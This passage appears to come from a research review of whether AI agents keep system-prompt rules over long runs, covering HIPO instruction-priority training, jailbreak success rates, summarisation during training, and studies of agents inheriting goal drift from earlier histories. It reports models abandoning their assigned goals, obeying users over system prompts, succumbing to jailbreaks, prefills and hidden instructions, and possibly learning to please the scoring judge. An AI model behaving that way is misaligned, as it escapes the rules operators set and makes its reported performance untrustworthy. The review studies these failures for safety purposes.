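Across five models, HIPO raised compliance from 0.56–0.64 to 0.68–0.70 when the system and user prompts conflicted. Usefulness on these pairs rose from 0.26–0.35 to 0.47–0.72. It also rose steeply when the prompts agreed, so much of that gain is unrelated to resolving conflicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that it scores highly, although the researchers report consistent results with other judges.

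A threshold of 0.7 applies to average compliance, so a model can meet it while ignoring some rules completely. That may be acceptable for rules about tone or format but not for a ban on deleting data. The model rewarded for compliance alone reached only 0.85 and was much less useful, which suggests a stricter threshold would reduce usefulness.

The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B a system prompt about safety and tried to get around it with jailbreaks. On the largest set, the attacks succeeded in 30.6% of cases with the original model and in 22.6% after training with HIPO. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 7.6% to 8.6% with HIPO, but to 28.1% when the model was instead trained to imitate good answers. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly with HIPO, from 59.5% to 59.2%.

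The researchers attribute the change in behavior to a shift of attention toward the distant system prompt. They measured attention in Qwen3-1.7B at the last token before the answer, averaged over 200 prompts and over the attention heads that attend furthest back. The system prompt's share of attention rose from 82.2% to 82.7%, and the share going to the most distant fifth of the text rose from 63.6% to 64.2%. These increases are statistically significant but very small compared with the change in behavior. The high starting values also suggest that the shares include the attention sink at the start of the context, so they are a poor measure of how much attention the words of the rules received.

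All of these experiments used one system prompt followed by one request, so "distant" means the beginning of a single prompt, and nobody can calculate a recovered share from the results. HIPO strengthens the priority of system prompts in short exchanges, but whether it still does so at turn 100 is untested.

### Training through compaction

A long-running agent works from summaries of its history, so its training should include them. In CompactionRL, by Li, Hou and colleagues, a model that reaches its context limit during training writes a summary, then continues from the summary and the most recent steps. Training uses the task's success or failure to adjust both how the model summarizes and how it acts.

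*RECAP* (2026) points out that this approach gives only indirect feedback on each summary, because task success also depends on the many actions, and possibly further summaries, that follow it. The researchers therefore add a signal that evaluates each summary directly.

The problem is worse for safety rules because, as with the trained memory and steering agents, rewarding only task success does not train the model to preserve a ban.

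A developer could end some training runs with a request that the lost rule forbids, and count the violations. The developer could also check every summary for the rule as soon as the model writes it, which gives much faster feedback but only teaches the model to copy the rule. Whether copying is enough depends on the model. The agents in *Governance Decay* never broke a rule that survived in the summary, but Varshney and Yadav's model correctly wrote that a rule no longer applied and then followed it anyway.

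### Continuing a history that has already gone wrong

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing models had been trained to keep their goals. They used the simulated stock portfolio from Arike and colleagues' work on copying. The system prompt told the agent to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and, when the agent has invested all its money, equals the share held in stocks that go against its goal.

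On their own, all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini did drift. The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps and continue for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually increased it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering mostly recognized the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered fully and consistently.

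A harder version used a history in which the agent was supposed to switch goals after 32 steps. Here only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps. Many other models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Most models drifted less when the switch came after 16 steps, so the length of the history seems to matter as well as the bad example in it.

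Unclear instructions explain part of the drift. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the system prompt spelled out that the budget included stocks the agent already held. An operator can clarify the prompt without retraining the model.

Menon and colleagues also tested how well the models rank instructions, by having a user directly contradict the system prompt's goal. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B came next, although it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually obeyed the user, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings. Skill at ranking instructions therefore predicted recovery poorly. This gives reason to doubt that training like HIPO's would help an agent whose own history contains violations, because such a history is an example to copy rather than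 a competing instruction.

The models also differed when they had generated the history themselves. After they had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the system prompt to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

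In a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, nearly all the models recovered from an inherited history. But the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, while messages reported deaths among critically ill patients. A model that departs from that instruction may be acting on its safety training, so a low drift score does not always indicate safer behavior.

The evidence is also limited because the first takeover experiment used a single GPT-4o-mini history, each stock experiment had ten runs, and the tested models date from 2025 or earlier. However, the newer models in *History Anchors* also differed widely.

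Developers' reports on new models touch on the same weakness. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but is slightly more susceptible to prefills, in which a tester writes part of the model's output and lets the model continue. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 matched or outperformed Opus 4.8 across its tests of agent safety, improving most at resisting instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Neither overall comparison can show whether a model follows its rules less often late in a run than at the start.
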